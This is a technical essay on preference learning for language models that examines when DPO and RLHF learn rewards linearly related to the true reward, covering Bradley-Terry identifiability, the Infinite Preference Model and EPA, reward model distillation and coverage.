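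Adjusting β is not enough when the slope differs between prompts. Suppose two equally common prompts both have the responses and rewards from the toy example, but the learned reward doubles every gap on the first prompt and halves every gap on the second. Training with β = 2 gives the optimal policy on the first prompt and a regret of 0.285 on the second. Training with β = 0.5 gives the optimal policy on the second and a regret of 0.366 on the first. The best single β is about 1.3, which still gives an average regret of 0.12. This reward model has perfect ranking accuracy, and on each prompt its scores are an exact linear function of the true reward.

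Adjusting β can also partly compensate for a curved relation. Training on the squashed reward with β = 0.1 makes its gaps of 0.1 count as gaps of 1, which is correct for *a*, *b* and *c*. The gap between *c* and *d* then counts as 28, so the policy almost never answers *d*. Since the optimal policy answers *d* only 3% of the time, the regret is just 0.033. But to find that value of β, a developer would need to know the true reward or compare finished policies.

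The size of the gaps can still matter when β is small in the objective itself, although order is enough when there is no penalty. At β = 0.1, the optimal toy policy answers *a* more than 99.99% of the time, and the doubled and swapped models have almost no regret. But the squashed model's regret rises to 0.34, because its gap of 0.1 between *a* and *b* is no larger than β and the policy keeps giving both answers. Its regret doesn't practically vanish until β is about 0.01. So order is enough only when β is small compared with the *learned* gaps between the best responses, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

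### When the optimal policy ranks a pair wrongly

A perfectly trained policy may still give the worse of two responses the higher probability. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, the true reward gap is 1, and β = 1. The odds start at 1 to 9, and training should multiply them by e, so the optimal probabilities are 0.23 and 0.77. A policy that gave each response a probability of 0.5 would rank the pair less badly but have a regret of 0.17. The optimal policy gives the better response the higher probability only when β is below 0.455.

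The log-ratio rewards of the two responses are 0.84 and −0.16, so their order and the gap between them are both correct. Evaluators therefore get different answers depending on whether they compare the log-ratio rewards, as RewardBench does for DPO models, or the policy's probabilities.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a preference-tuned model was at least as likely to generate the chosen response as the rejected one. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Zephyr 7B DPO and other models did so on less than 60% of pairs across several common preference datasets. The example shows that an optimal policy can also score low, so these results don't necessarily mean that training failed.

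Chen and colleagues worked out how low. If a proportion α of people prefer the chosen response, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal odds are the reference odds multiplied by (α / (1 − α)) to the power 1/β. This is the odds rule from earlier, with the reward gap written as the log-odds of the labellers' choices. Using the proportions of raters in the AlpacaFarm validation set, they calculated the accuracy that a perfectly trained policy would have, over a range of values of β:

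| Likelihood used for ranking | Observed accuracy of four models | Median accuracy of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 40–42% | 93–99% |
| Adjusted for length | 53–54% | 73–98% |

The influence of the reference policy therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The figures for the optimal policy are probably somewhat too high, since Chen and colleagues treated unanimous ratings as nearly certain, and a few raters can agree by chance. But correcting for this seems unlikely to close a gap of 50 percentage points. Length explains some of the rest, because chosen responses tend to be longer and a longer text has a lower total probability.

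The larger reason seems to be that training stops far from the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained three language models with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. In the Pythia 2.8B run, which they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because training widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

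They also derived how low the DPO loss on a pair must go before the policy's probabilities rank it correctly. For the example above, the threshold is 0.105. The loss on that pair is 0.313 at the optimal policy, so training would have to overshoot the optimum to correct the ranking. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.589, which is above the optimal loss, so a wrong ranking would show that training had fallen short of the optimum.

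Chen and colleagues don't recommend this kind of accuracy as a measure of quality, and another of their experiments supports that. Early in DPO training, accuracy rose together with the win rate, the share of responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a baseline's. As the model moved further from the reference policy, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### The scale of the true reward

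One can object that a true reward has no natural unit. Nobody can say whether one answer is 1 point or 10 points better than another, so requiring a slope of exactly 1 seems meaningless.

The Bradley-Terry model does supply a unit, though, in which a reward gap of 1 means that labellers prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time. If all the true gaps were twice as large, labellers would choose the higher-reward response more often. Chen and colleagues' version of the odds rule shows this, because it contains the choice proportions, the reference policy and β, but no reward.

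Researchers can use another unit if they also convert β. Multiplying both the reward and β by 10 multiplies every policy's value by 10 and leaves the optimal policy the same. A slope of 1 therefore means that the learned reward is in the same unit as β. When experiments use a stronger model's score in place of the true reward, the score's scale is likewise arbitrary until the researchers choose a β to go with it.

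A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. Li and Yan report that the best values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were around 0.01 and 0.02. Hong and colleagues fixed β at 0.01 when comparing training methods, reasoning that β is part of the objective and not a setting to tune for each method. If the reward is in Bradley-Terry units, a β of 0.01 means that a 73% preference should multiply the odds between two responses by e¹⁰⁰, which, taken literally, overrides almost anything in the reference policy.

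The objection is stronger when labellers are more reliable on some prompts than on others. Suppose they judge recipes carefully but often guess on medical questions. The same difference in quality then produces smaller log-odds on the medical questions, and a reward model that fits the choices perfectly will have a lower slope there. The slope relative to the quality the developer cares about therefore varies between prompts, and no single β corrects it. The condition still correctly describes what the objective requires, but the assumption that the labellers' choices reveal the true reward has failed. That failure matters for the separate question of whether DPO can reach slope-1 linearity from preference data.

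### What each use of a reward requires

Some training methods rescale the rewards, which changes the condition. The best-known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

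Vojnovic and Yun point out that shifting or rescaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. The doubled model is therefore as good as the true reward here, and so is a reward model whose slope differs between prompts. A curved relation still distorts the advantages. In a group that contains each toy response once, the true reward gives *c* an advantage of −0.45, while the squashed reward gives it +0.50, so training would make *c* more likely when it should make it less likely. The swapped model gets the sign right for all four responses.

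When each group has only two responses, the better one always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so only the order matters. The squashed model then does no harm, and the swapped model is wrong only when the pair is *c* and *d*.

The drawback of this tolerance is that GRPO discards real differences in scale as well as mistaken ones. A prompt whose responses are nearly equal in quality affects the policy as strongly as one whose responses differ greatly. Vojnovic and Yun show that the policy GRPO converges to differs from π\* for this reason and because the gradient of its penalty differs from that of the usual KL term. Dropping the division by the standard deviation and using the KL divergence directly would restore the RLHF solution, but it would also restore the requirement of a slope of 1.

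The table shows how the learned reward must relate to the true reward for each use. Here h is any strictly increasing function, which may differ between prompts, and k is a positive number.

| Use of the reward | Required relation for each prompt | Toy models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | r̂ = h(r) | Shifted, doubled, squashed |
| KL-regularised optimisation with a given β | r̂ = r + C(x) | Shifted |
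| KL-regularised optimisation with β tuned to the reward model | r̂ = k r + C(x), with the same k for all prompts | Shifted, doubled |
| Policy gradients with rewards standardised per prompt, groups of three or more | r̂ = k(x) r + C(x) | Shifted, doubled |
| Policy gradients with rewards standardised per prompt, groups of two | r̂ = h(r) | Shifted, doubled, squashed |
| Training with an absolute minimum for the expected reward | r̂ = r | None |

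## Why preference data may not secure the linear relation

If labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO with enough labels should learn a log-ratio reward that is linear in the true reward with slope 1, as the RLHF objective requires for a given β. This is because the expected loss on a pair is lowest when the learned gap equals the log-odds of the labellers' choices, and under Bradley-Terry those log-odds equal the true gap.

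Hong and colleagues think this conclusion is premature. The argument for DPO works if exactly one log-ratio reward minimises the loss. If several do, only one satisfies slope-1 linearity, and the loss does not favour it over the others. Whether there are several depends on which responses the labellers compared.

### When comparisons determine the rewards

*Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (L. R. Ford, 1957) gives the condition under which the Bradley-Terry rewards that best fit the labels are finite and unique up to an additive constant. However the responses are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. Equivalently, in a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, every response must be reachable from every other by following the arrows.

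The condition fails when the comparison graph is disconnected. Suppose labellers compare *a* with *b* many times and *c* with *d* many times, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. The labels imply a reward gap of 1 within each pair but contain no information about how *b* compares with *c*, so adding 5 to the rewards of *c* and *d* leaves the loss unchanged. A policy optimised for those rewards answers *c* or *d* 95% of the time instead of the optimal 12%, and its regret is 1.84. The reward model still ranks the compared pairs with 100% accuracy.

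The condition also fails if some response never loses. Suppose labellers compare all six pairs, and *a* happens to win every comparison it is in. The graph is connected, but no arrow leads to *a*. Raising the reward for *a* always improves the fit to the labels, so its estimate grows without limit.

If *a* never loses in the data, more labels on the same pairs will eventually fix the problem, because under the Bradley-Terry model even *d* beats *a* about 5% of the time. But if the only pairs labeled are *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, no number of labels will connect them without also comparing *a* or *b* with *c* or *d*.

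Preference datasets for language models usually have one pair per prompt and one label per pair. The graph for such a prompt has a single arrow between two responses and leaves every other possible response unconnected, so it fails Ford's condition in both ways. Hong and colleagues cite later work by Bong and Rinaldo for the loosest sufficient conditions known, and say that to their knowledge nobody has studied how to apply them to DPO. No necessary and sufficient condition is known when the number of candidate responses is infinite. The requirement would also have to hold separately for every prompt.

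### A response that never appears in the data

Hong and colleagues prove the failure for a very common case. If some response y\* never appears in any pair for a prompt, then any minimiser of the DPO loss is one of infinitely many. The proof constructs the others:

1. Take a policy that minimises the loss, and multiply the probability of every response except y\* by the same factor, which must be less than 1.
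2. Give the probability that this frees to y\*. The probabilities still sum to 1, so this is a valid policy.
3. The log-ratio rewards of all the other responses have fallen by the same amount, so the gaps between them are unchanged.
4. The loss contains only those gaps, so it is unchanged too.

One can equally take probability away from y\* and share it among the rest, until y\* has none left.

In the toy case, suppose labellers compare *a*, *b* and *c* equally often and without limit, but never see *d*. Then each policy in the table minimises the DPO loss.

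| Probability of *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* | DPO loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.665 | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.032 (optimal) | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.197 | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.045 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.51 | 2.77 |

The policy in the last row gives the worst response 90% of the time, but its log-ratio rewards for *a*, *b* and *c* are in the right order and exactly 1 apart. Neither ranking accuracy nor any other test on those three responses would therefore reveal a problem. This happens even with unlimited labels, and Hong and colleagues conclude that their result refutes the popular claim that DPO will work better given enough data.

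Training finds the minimiser in the middle row if each response has its own adjustable score and gradient descent starts from the uniform reference policy. Each update raises the score of one of *a*, *b* and *c* and lowers the score of another by the same amount, so the average of their scores never changes. The score of *d* doesn't change either, so the policy treats *d* as an average response. This result is much better than the last row, but only because of the starting point and the way the policy stores its probabilities.

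The main objection to applying the proposition to real training is that a language model doesn't have a separate score for each response. The proof assumes a network that can represent any policy, but in practice an update for one text also changes the probabilities of others. If *d* resembles *c*, training on *c* may lower *d* as well. This sharing might push the policy towards the right minimiser, but it can also push it away, as in Razin and colleagues' account of different wordings of one answer. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong et al., 2025) also points out that DPO may no longer be equivalent to RLHF with an optimal reward when training is constrained.

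In a summary for general readers, Hong and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as adequate for training reward models in general, but flawed when used for DPO's log-ratio rewards. That seems too favorable to explicit reward models. If *d* is missing from the data, the labels provide just as little information about what score an explicit model should give it. In practice, though, an explicit model must score *d* whenever a policy generates it, so a developer can look at that score and collect labels if it seems wrong. Offline DPO has no step at which *d* is scored.

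### Labels that all point one way

When each pair has only one label, the winner has won every comparison with the loser. The Bradley-Terry loss on that pair therefore keeps falling as the predicted reward gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and reaches zero only at an infinite gap. Collecting more labels per pair fixes this slowly. If five people compare *a* with *b*, there is a 21% chance that all five choose *a*. For *a* and *d*, which have a larger true gap, the chance is 78%, so the pairs with the largest true gaps are the most likely to have labels that fit an infinite gap best.

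Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyze DPO when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. They prove that the loss is then at its minimum for any policy that gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response a probability above zero, however small.

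Suppose a dataset has two labels, *a* over *b* and *c* over *d*. A policy that answers *c* 99.9% of the time and *a* 0.1% of the time fits it perfectly. So does a policy that gives *a* and *c* a probability of one in a million each and puts the rest on a fifth response that isn't in the dataset. Neither policy gives *b*, the second-best response, which should have a probability of 0.24. Fisch and colleagues show that a larger β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change where training ends up.

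Fisch and colleagues also study a very simple language model, a bag of words, which picks each token independently of the others. Suppose the chosen response is "the food was very good" and the rejected one is "the food was very bad". The two differ only in the last word, so DPO raises the probability of "good" and lowers that of "bad". Since the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one, the more likely "good" becomes, the less probability is left for "the", "food", "was" and "very". The text that gains most is "good good good good good", while the chosen response eventually becomes less likely. In this model, the problem is worse when the two responses are similar. Early stopping helps with similar pairs but underfits pairs that differ more. A real language model uses context, so it won't fail in quite this way, though they cite several studies that observed falling probabilities for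 chosen responses.

Stopping training early keeps the gaps finite, but their size then depends on when training stopped, and small differences in how far it went can have large effects on other pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three options, *i*, *j* and *k*. One model predicts that *i* beats *k* with probability 0.9999, and another predicts 0.9801. Both predict that *k* beats *j* with probability 0.02. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that *i* beats *j* with probability 0.995 under the first model and 0.50 under the second. The two models' reward gaps between *i* and *k* differ by 5.3, so at β = 1 the odds between *i* and *k* in the optimal policy would differ by a factor of about 200.

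### When labellers do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

So far the labels have followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the problem has been too few labels or too few pairs covered. If people's choices don't follow that model, even unlimited labels on every pair can give the wrong reward.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models labellers who look at some pairs more carefully than others. The log-odds of a choice are the true reward gap multiplied by an attention factor, plus a term for habits such as favouring whichever response comes first. Labellers can then split evenly on a pair because the responses are equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that takes effort to notice. A Bradley-Terry reward model treats both cases as a small reward gap.

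If the attention factor is the same for every pair, it does little harm, because the learned reward is a multiple of the true reward and a developer can correct for that by adjusting β. Uneven attention does more harm. In Xing's three-item example, labellers attend ten times as closely when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. Every majority favours the better item, but the fitted rewards wrongly put B above A.

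The toy responses *a*, *b* and *c* show how this can happen. The attention factors below have the same ten-to-one ratio, and the last column comes from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to unlimited labels, split equally among the pairs.

| Pair | True gap | Attention factor | Log-odds of the choices | Share choosing the better response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | −0.11 |
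| *b* over *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.63 |
| *a* over *c* | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.52 |

Response *b* beats *c* convincingly because labellers look closely at that pair. Response *a* is better than *b*, but labellers barely look when comparing *a* with *c*, so *a* wins only 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to both results with one score per response gives *b* the highest score.

No reward can fit these choices exactly. The log-odds from *a* to *b* to *c* add up to 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, but the log-odds directly from *a* to *c* are 0.2. Xing proves that a Bradley-Terry reward exists for a connected set of comparisons if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Here they sum to 1. The majorities are transitive, so checking them for cycles would not reveal the problem.

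Ranking accuracy is a better guide than the training loss in this case. A developer who selected the reward model by Bradley-Terry loss would choose the wrong order. With enough labels, selecting by accuracy would give the right one, because the true order agrees with 61.0% of the labels and the fitted order with 57.7%.

Preference data can pass the cycle test even when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose labellers like familiar formats, so each response's reward includes a fixed bonus for its format. The log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle, and a reward model can fit them exactly, but the learned reward then includes the bonus. Xing also shows that, without further restrictions, choice probabilities alone can't separate the reward from attention and habit.

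Xing found some evidence of this problem in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes had a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would produce, so no single score per model can reproduce them. That result concerns comparisons between models, not between responses to one prompt, so it doesn't show how large the distortion is in a typical preference dataset. To handle intransitive preferences, Zhang and colleagues represent each response with a vector instead of a single number. Such a model can fit cycles, but it gives up the true reward, and with it the linear relation that the RLHF objective needs.

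### The Infinite Preference Model

Hong and colleagues' own remedy is to replace the Bradley-Terry model while keeping the true reward. Their Infinite Preference Model describes the probability that people prefer a response to every other possible response:

p(y | x) = exp r(x, y) / (sum of exp r(x, y′) over all possible responses y′)

This is the preference distribution that appeared earlier in Vojnovic and Yun's account of the optimal policy. In the toy case it makes *a* the favourite with probability 64% and *d* with probability 3%. It is an energy-based model, which assigns each response a number, then exponentiates and rescales the numbers to get probabilities. To fit it, one replaces r with the log-ratio reward and maximises the likelihood of people's favourites.

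This has only one solution because the expected negative log-likelihood is lowest only when the model's distribution equals the true one. Taking logarithms of both distributions then gives r̂ = r + C(x) for every response. Every response is always in the denominator here, so any extra probability given to *d* has to come from the others. The argument doesn't work for Bradley-Terry because the denominator there contains just two responses, so a response that nobody compares never enters the loss.

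The theorem assumes that only a finite set of responses, however large, has any chance of being someone's favourite, and that the true reward of every response outside that set tends to minus infinity. Hong and colleagues call these assumptions mild. They are reasonable when the excluded responses are random strings of characters, but they also imply that the optimal policy never gives a response from outside the set, even one that is only mediocre.

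A unique solution can still be wrong if the data are incomplete. Suppose again that nobody shows *d* to the labellers. It is then never a favourite, so fitting the Infinite Preference Model gives it a probability of zero. The regret is only 0.03, because the optimal policy rarely answers *d* anyway. If the missing response is *a* instead, the fitted policy never gives the best response and its regret is 1.03, almost twice that of the reference policy. DPO would have left the probability of *a* undetermined. Fitting the Infinite Preference Model sets it to zero, which amounts to assuming that responses missing from the data are poor. That assumption is usually right for arbitrary text, but it is wrong for a good answer that nobody sampled.

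### Energy Preference Alignment

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, so Hong and colleagues approximate it with a handful. Their loss, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), is

L_EPA = − average of log [ exp r̂(x, y⁺) / (exp r̂(x, y⁺) + sum of exp r̂(x, y⁻)) ]

where r̂ is the log-ratio reward and the sum is over several negatives, responses to contrast with the chosen one. Strong negatives are the rejected responses to the same prompt. Weak negatives are responses written for other prompts, which almost nobody would prefer and which cost nothing to collect. With one strong negative and no weak ones, the formula is exactly the DPO loss.

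Each negative influences the policy in proportion to its share of the denominator. At the start of training all log-ratio rewards are zero, so with one strong and one weak negative, each has a share of one third. If the weak negative's reward falls to −5 while the other two rewards stay at zero, its share drops to 0.3% and it has almost no influence. Hong and colleagues therefore interpret weak negatives as a form of regularisation. They do little unless the policy starts to assign more probability to obviously bad responses, as can happen under DPO.

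The approximation brings back the problem the Infinite Preference Model was meant to solve. EPA depends only on the gaps between the responses it includes. If a text never appears among the positives or negatives for a prompt, the construction from Hong and colleagues' proof still works: one can move probability to that text from everything else without changing the EPA loss. EPA supplies far more contrasts than DPO, since any response in the dataset can serve as a weak negative, but a fluent, on-topic, slightly wrong answer that resembles nothing in the dataset is as unconstrained as before.

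Hong and colleagues claimed in the abstract of their first version that EPA's approximation error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives. The published abstract omits this claim and presents EPA as a simple objective, adapted from earlier work on energy-based models, that shows the practical value of the approach. This more modest description fits the loss better because the theorem behind the original claim requires negatives that come from a particular kind of random perturbation of the chosen responses. Responses to other prompts are only a rough substitute for these.

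### The Mistral-7B experiments

Hong and colleagues tested EPA on a fine-tuned version of the language model Mistral-7B. They trained on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, scored by GPT-4. In the paired version of the data, the chosen response is the best of the four. They trained each model for three passes over the data with β = 0.01 and kept the checkpoint with the best score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 160 conversations from 1 to 10. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often GPT-4-turbo, acting as judge, picks the model's answers over its own on 805 prompts. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

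| Training on pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 8.2% | 5.5% | 6.44 |
| DPO | 17.4% | 15.2% | 7.55 |
| EPA, one weak negative | 21.1% | 20.6% | 7.29 |
| EPA, two weak negatives | 19.2% | 19.3% | 7.71 |
| EPA, six weak negatives | 16.6% | 15.8% | 7.57 |
| Two weak negatives and no strong one | 9.4% | 6.7% | 6.57 |

In the main comparison, EPA with two weak negatives scored 19.2% and DPO scored 17.4%. This difference is not conclusive, because sampling error alone is roughly 1.4 percentage points on each figure with 805 prompts, and each result comes from a single training run. The difference in raw win rate is larger. Other offline methods did worse than DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pulls the gap between the two log-ratio rewards towards a fixed constant, scored 13.0%.

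Weak negatives are nearly useless alone, since a model learns little about good answers from seeing that they beat irrelevant ones. They help when combined with strong negatives, most clearly in training on all four responses, where the chosen response has three strong negatives. In that setting, the length-controlled win rate was 17.3% without weak negatives, 22.0% with two and 24.5% with eight.

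Part of the benefit may come from the extra data rather than the new preference model. Hong and colleagues checked this by giving DPO the same weak negatives as additional rejected responses. With one weak negative per pair, DPO's win rate rose from 17.4% to 19.0%, compared with 21.1% for EPA. With two, DPO reached 18.5% and EPA 19.2%.

EPA also has drawbacks. It needs more memory and computation than DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 46%, while EPA left it at 42%.

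### Whether better scores mean a more linear reward

Hong and colleagues take the benchmark results as support for their model's theoretical superiority. In their theory, the Infinite Preference Model leads to slope-1 linearity, which in turn leads to the optimum of the RLHF objective. The benchmark scores would confirm this only if they rose as the log-ratio reward got closer to the slope-1 line, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

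AlpacaEval and MT-Bench measure only how much a judge likes the responses, which corresponds to the reward term of the objective. They don't penalize divergence from the reference policy. In the toy case, the doubled reward model's slope is too steep, so it produces a policy with a higher expected reward than the optimal policy. A method with the same error could therefore win on both benchmarks.

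The theory predicts that more weak negatives will give a better approximation, but with pairs the win rate fell from 21.1% to 16.6% as the number of negatives rose from one to six. The order was different on MT-Bench, where the best score came with two negatives.

The strongest counterexample is a modification of DPO that Hong and colleagues tested themselves. It adds a margin, so the loss becomes small only when the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed amount. DPO with a margin reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.3%, compared with 19.2% for plain EPA with two weak negatives, although they did not hold β fixed for this kind of comparison. With Bradley-Terry labels and a margin of 1, the loss on a pair is lowest when a true gap of 1 becomes 1.65 and a true gap of 2 becomes 2.88. These gaps are inconsistent, because two gaps of 1.65 add up to 3.30, not 2.88.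 The margin therefore moves the minimiser away from slope-1 linearity, yet it improved the score by more than EPA did.

A theoretical argument supports margins, but it concerns only the order of responses. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that, for neural networks, a DPO loss close to the best attainable does not guarantee correct ranking. If two responses are so similar that every network in the class gives them almost the same score, a network that scores them exactly equal has nearly the lowest attainable loss but fails to rank them. A margin rules out such solutions. But a fixed margin also forces a difference in score between responses that mean the same thing, so Mohri and Zhong scale theirs by how much the two responses differ in meaning. Their method won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text.

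Another experiment by Hong and colleagues is more relevant to the theory. They trained DPO and EPA with seven values of β between 0.01 and 0.5, then measured each policy's GPT-4 score and KL divergence on the 80 single-turn MT-Bench prompts. At the same KL divergence, EPA generally scored higher than DPO when the divergence was high, and the two were indistinguishable when it was low. This is good evidence that EPA sometimes finds a better trade-off between the two terms of the objective, but it doesn't show that either method is near the best possible trade-off.

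Only a direct comparison of the learned and true rewards can show whether they are linearly related, and the first version of the paper has one in an appendix. Hong and colleagues compared the log-ratio rewards with the GPT-4 scores on 500 test prompts, each with four scored responses. For each prompt, they computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a straight line of any positive slope. They also fitted a line with its slope fixed at 1 and summed the squared errors.

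| Training | Average correlation | Average squared error around the slope-1 line |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 5.78 |
| EPA, one strong and two weak negatives | 0.58 | 5.26 |
| EPA, three strong and two weak negatives | 0.58 | 5.01 |

EPA is closer to the line than DPO on both measures, and plots of the worst-fitting prompts show the same. But a correlation of 0.58 is far from 1, and the errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. An untrained policy has a log-ratio reward of zero for every response, so its error is the spread of the four scores around their average. For scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, that error would be 5.0, about the same as for the trained models.

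There is also no reason to expect a slope of 1 here. The pairs come from GPT-4 scores, with the highest-scoring response always chosen, so the labels don't record how many points separate the two responses. A policy trained on them would learn a slope of 1 relative to the GPT-4 scale only if β and the length of training happened to produce it. Correlation is therefore the fairer of the two tests, because it doesn't depend on the size of the slope.

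In the same appendix, Hong and colleagues dismiss ranking metrics as not meaningful for log-ratio rewards in offline alignment, because slope-1 linearity is a much stronger requirement than correct order. They are right that high accuracy doesn't establish linearity, but low accuracy against the true reward does rule it out, because a reward with that linear relation would rank every pair correctly.

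### Regression on an explicit reward model

Fisch and colleagues take a different approach and bring the explicit reward model back. They fit one to the preference labels, use it to score pairs of responses, and train the policy so that the gap between its log-ratio rewards matches the gap between those scores. The loss is

average of [ (r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)) − (β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))) ]²

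where r̂ is the explicit reward model. They call this reward model distillation. It is still offline, because a developer can compute all the scores once, before training the policy, and the policy generates nothing. The reward model can also be smaller or larger than the policy.

Fisch and colleagues prove that, on a sufficiently diverse set of responses, minimising this loss gives the same policy as optimising the RLHF objective with r̂. The method avoids infinite gaps because each pair has a finite target, instead of a label for which a larger gap always lowers the loss. Covering more responses is also cheaper because the pairs need no human labels. A developer can have a language model write as many responses as the budget allows and connect parts of the comparison graph that labellers never reached.

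The gaps for those extra responses are only as accurate as the explicit reward model's predictions. Suppose *d* is missing from the labels but present in the distillation data. If the reward model generalises well and gives *d* a score of 0, the policy is optimal. If *d* is confidently written and the reward model scores it as highly as *a*, the policy answers *d* 40% of the time and has a regret of 0.72, worse than the untrained reference policy's 0.55.

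To reduce this dependence, Fisch and colleagues also train against a family of reward models, all reasonably consistent with the labels, and aim to maximise improvement under the least favourable one. In their experiments, distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, especially in the version with several reward models. Using several models protects against errors that only some of them make, but not against a habit of the labellers that all of them have learned.

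A low distillation loss shows only that the policy matches the explicit reward model. The loss can fall to zero even when the target is the squashed reward model.

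## On which responses the relation must hold

Slope-1 linearity must hold for every possible response to a prompt, but a test can cover only a sample. Some violations cause far more regret than others, so the choice of sample matters.

### Which errors cause regret

Write δ(x, y) for the learned reward minus the true reward. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward has

regret = average of δ under the trained policy − β log(average of exp(δ/β) under the optimal policy)

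Regret equals β KL(π ‖ π\*), where the trained policy π is the optimal policy π\* multiplied by exp(δ/β) and rescaled. An error δ in the score of a response that neither policy ever gives therefore does no harm. The reference policy doesn't appear in the formula, but both policies are reweighted versions of it. When β is large, all three are nearly the same, so a sample from the reference policy is enough, but they differ more as β falls.

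Adding a fifth response, *e*, to the toy case shows how a rare response can cause trouble. The reference policy gives *e* a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other four. The true reward of *e* is 0, the same as that of *d*. Here the learned reward is exactly right for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* but too high by δ for *e*. This error multiplies the odds of *e* against each of the others by exp(δ/β). For an error of 4, that factor is 55 at β = 1, about 3,000 at β = 0.5 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the trained policy answers with *e*.

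| Learned reward of *e* | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.01% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 58.3% | over 99.9% |

Giving *e* a learned reward of 3 does little damage at any β, because this only matches the reward of *a*, and *e* starts out 250 times less likely. A learned reward is dangerous when it puts a rare response above the best common one. For small β, *e* becomes more likely than *a* once its learned reward exceeds that of *a* by about 5.5β, which is 0.55 at β = 0.1 and 0.055 at β = 0.01.

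Overestimates are also worse than underestimates of the same size. At β = 1, scoring *e* at 6 instead of 0 causes a regret of 0.245, the same as for the squashed model, while scoring it at −6 causes a regret of 0.0001. If the true reward of *e* were 6 and the model scored it at 0, the regret would be 0.05, because the policy would miss a rare but excellent answer.

Ranking accuracy on pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy would barely reflect this, because fewer than 0.3% of those pairs include *e*.

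### Mismatched responses after DPO

In a preliminary experiment, Hong and colleagues compared the log-ratio rewards of chosen and rejected responses with those of mismatched responses, which were written for other prompts. Mismatched responses have very low true reward, so if log-ratio reward is linear in true reward with slope 1, their log-ratio rewards should be far below those of ordinary rejected responses. After DPO training, they were not substantially lower, which led Hong and colleagues to add weak negatives in EPA.

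The experiment is good evidence against linearity over all responses, but weaker evidence that the policy is bad, because the reference policy already gives a mismatched response a tiny probability. Suppose this probability is 10⁻³⁰, β = 1, and the log-ratio reward is 0 when it should be −10. The trained policy then gives the response a probability of 10⁻³⁰ instead of about 5 × 10⁻³⁵, which makes no practical difference to regret.

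An upward drift would be more serious and, at small β, easy to overlook. At β = 0.01, the value Hong and colleagues used in their main comparisons, a log-ratio reward of 0.1 means training has made a response 22,000 times more likely. A log-ratio reward of 0.69 would mean a response's probability had risen from 10⁻³⁰ to nearly 1.

### Coverage

Mismatched responses are easy to collect and recognise as bad. A harder problem is that the data may lack responses a good policy would give. Reinforcement learning theorists use the term "coverage" for the requirement that the data include such responses often enough.

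Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with a coverage coefficient, on the assumption that the preference pairs come from the reference policy:

C(π) = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses generated by π

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy. In the original toy case, it is 1.9 for the optimal policy at β = 1 and 4 for a policy that always answers *a*. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.001 has a coefficient of 1,000.

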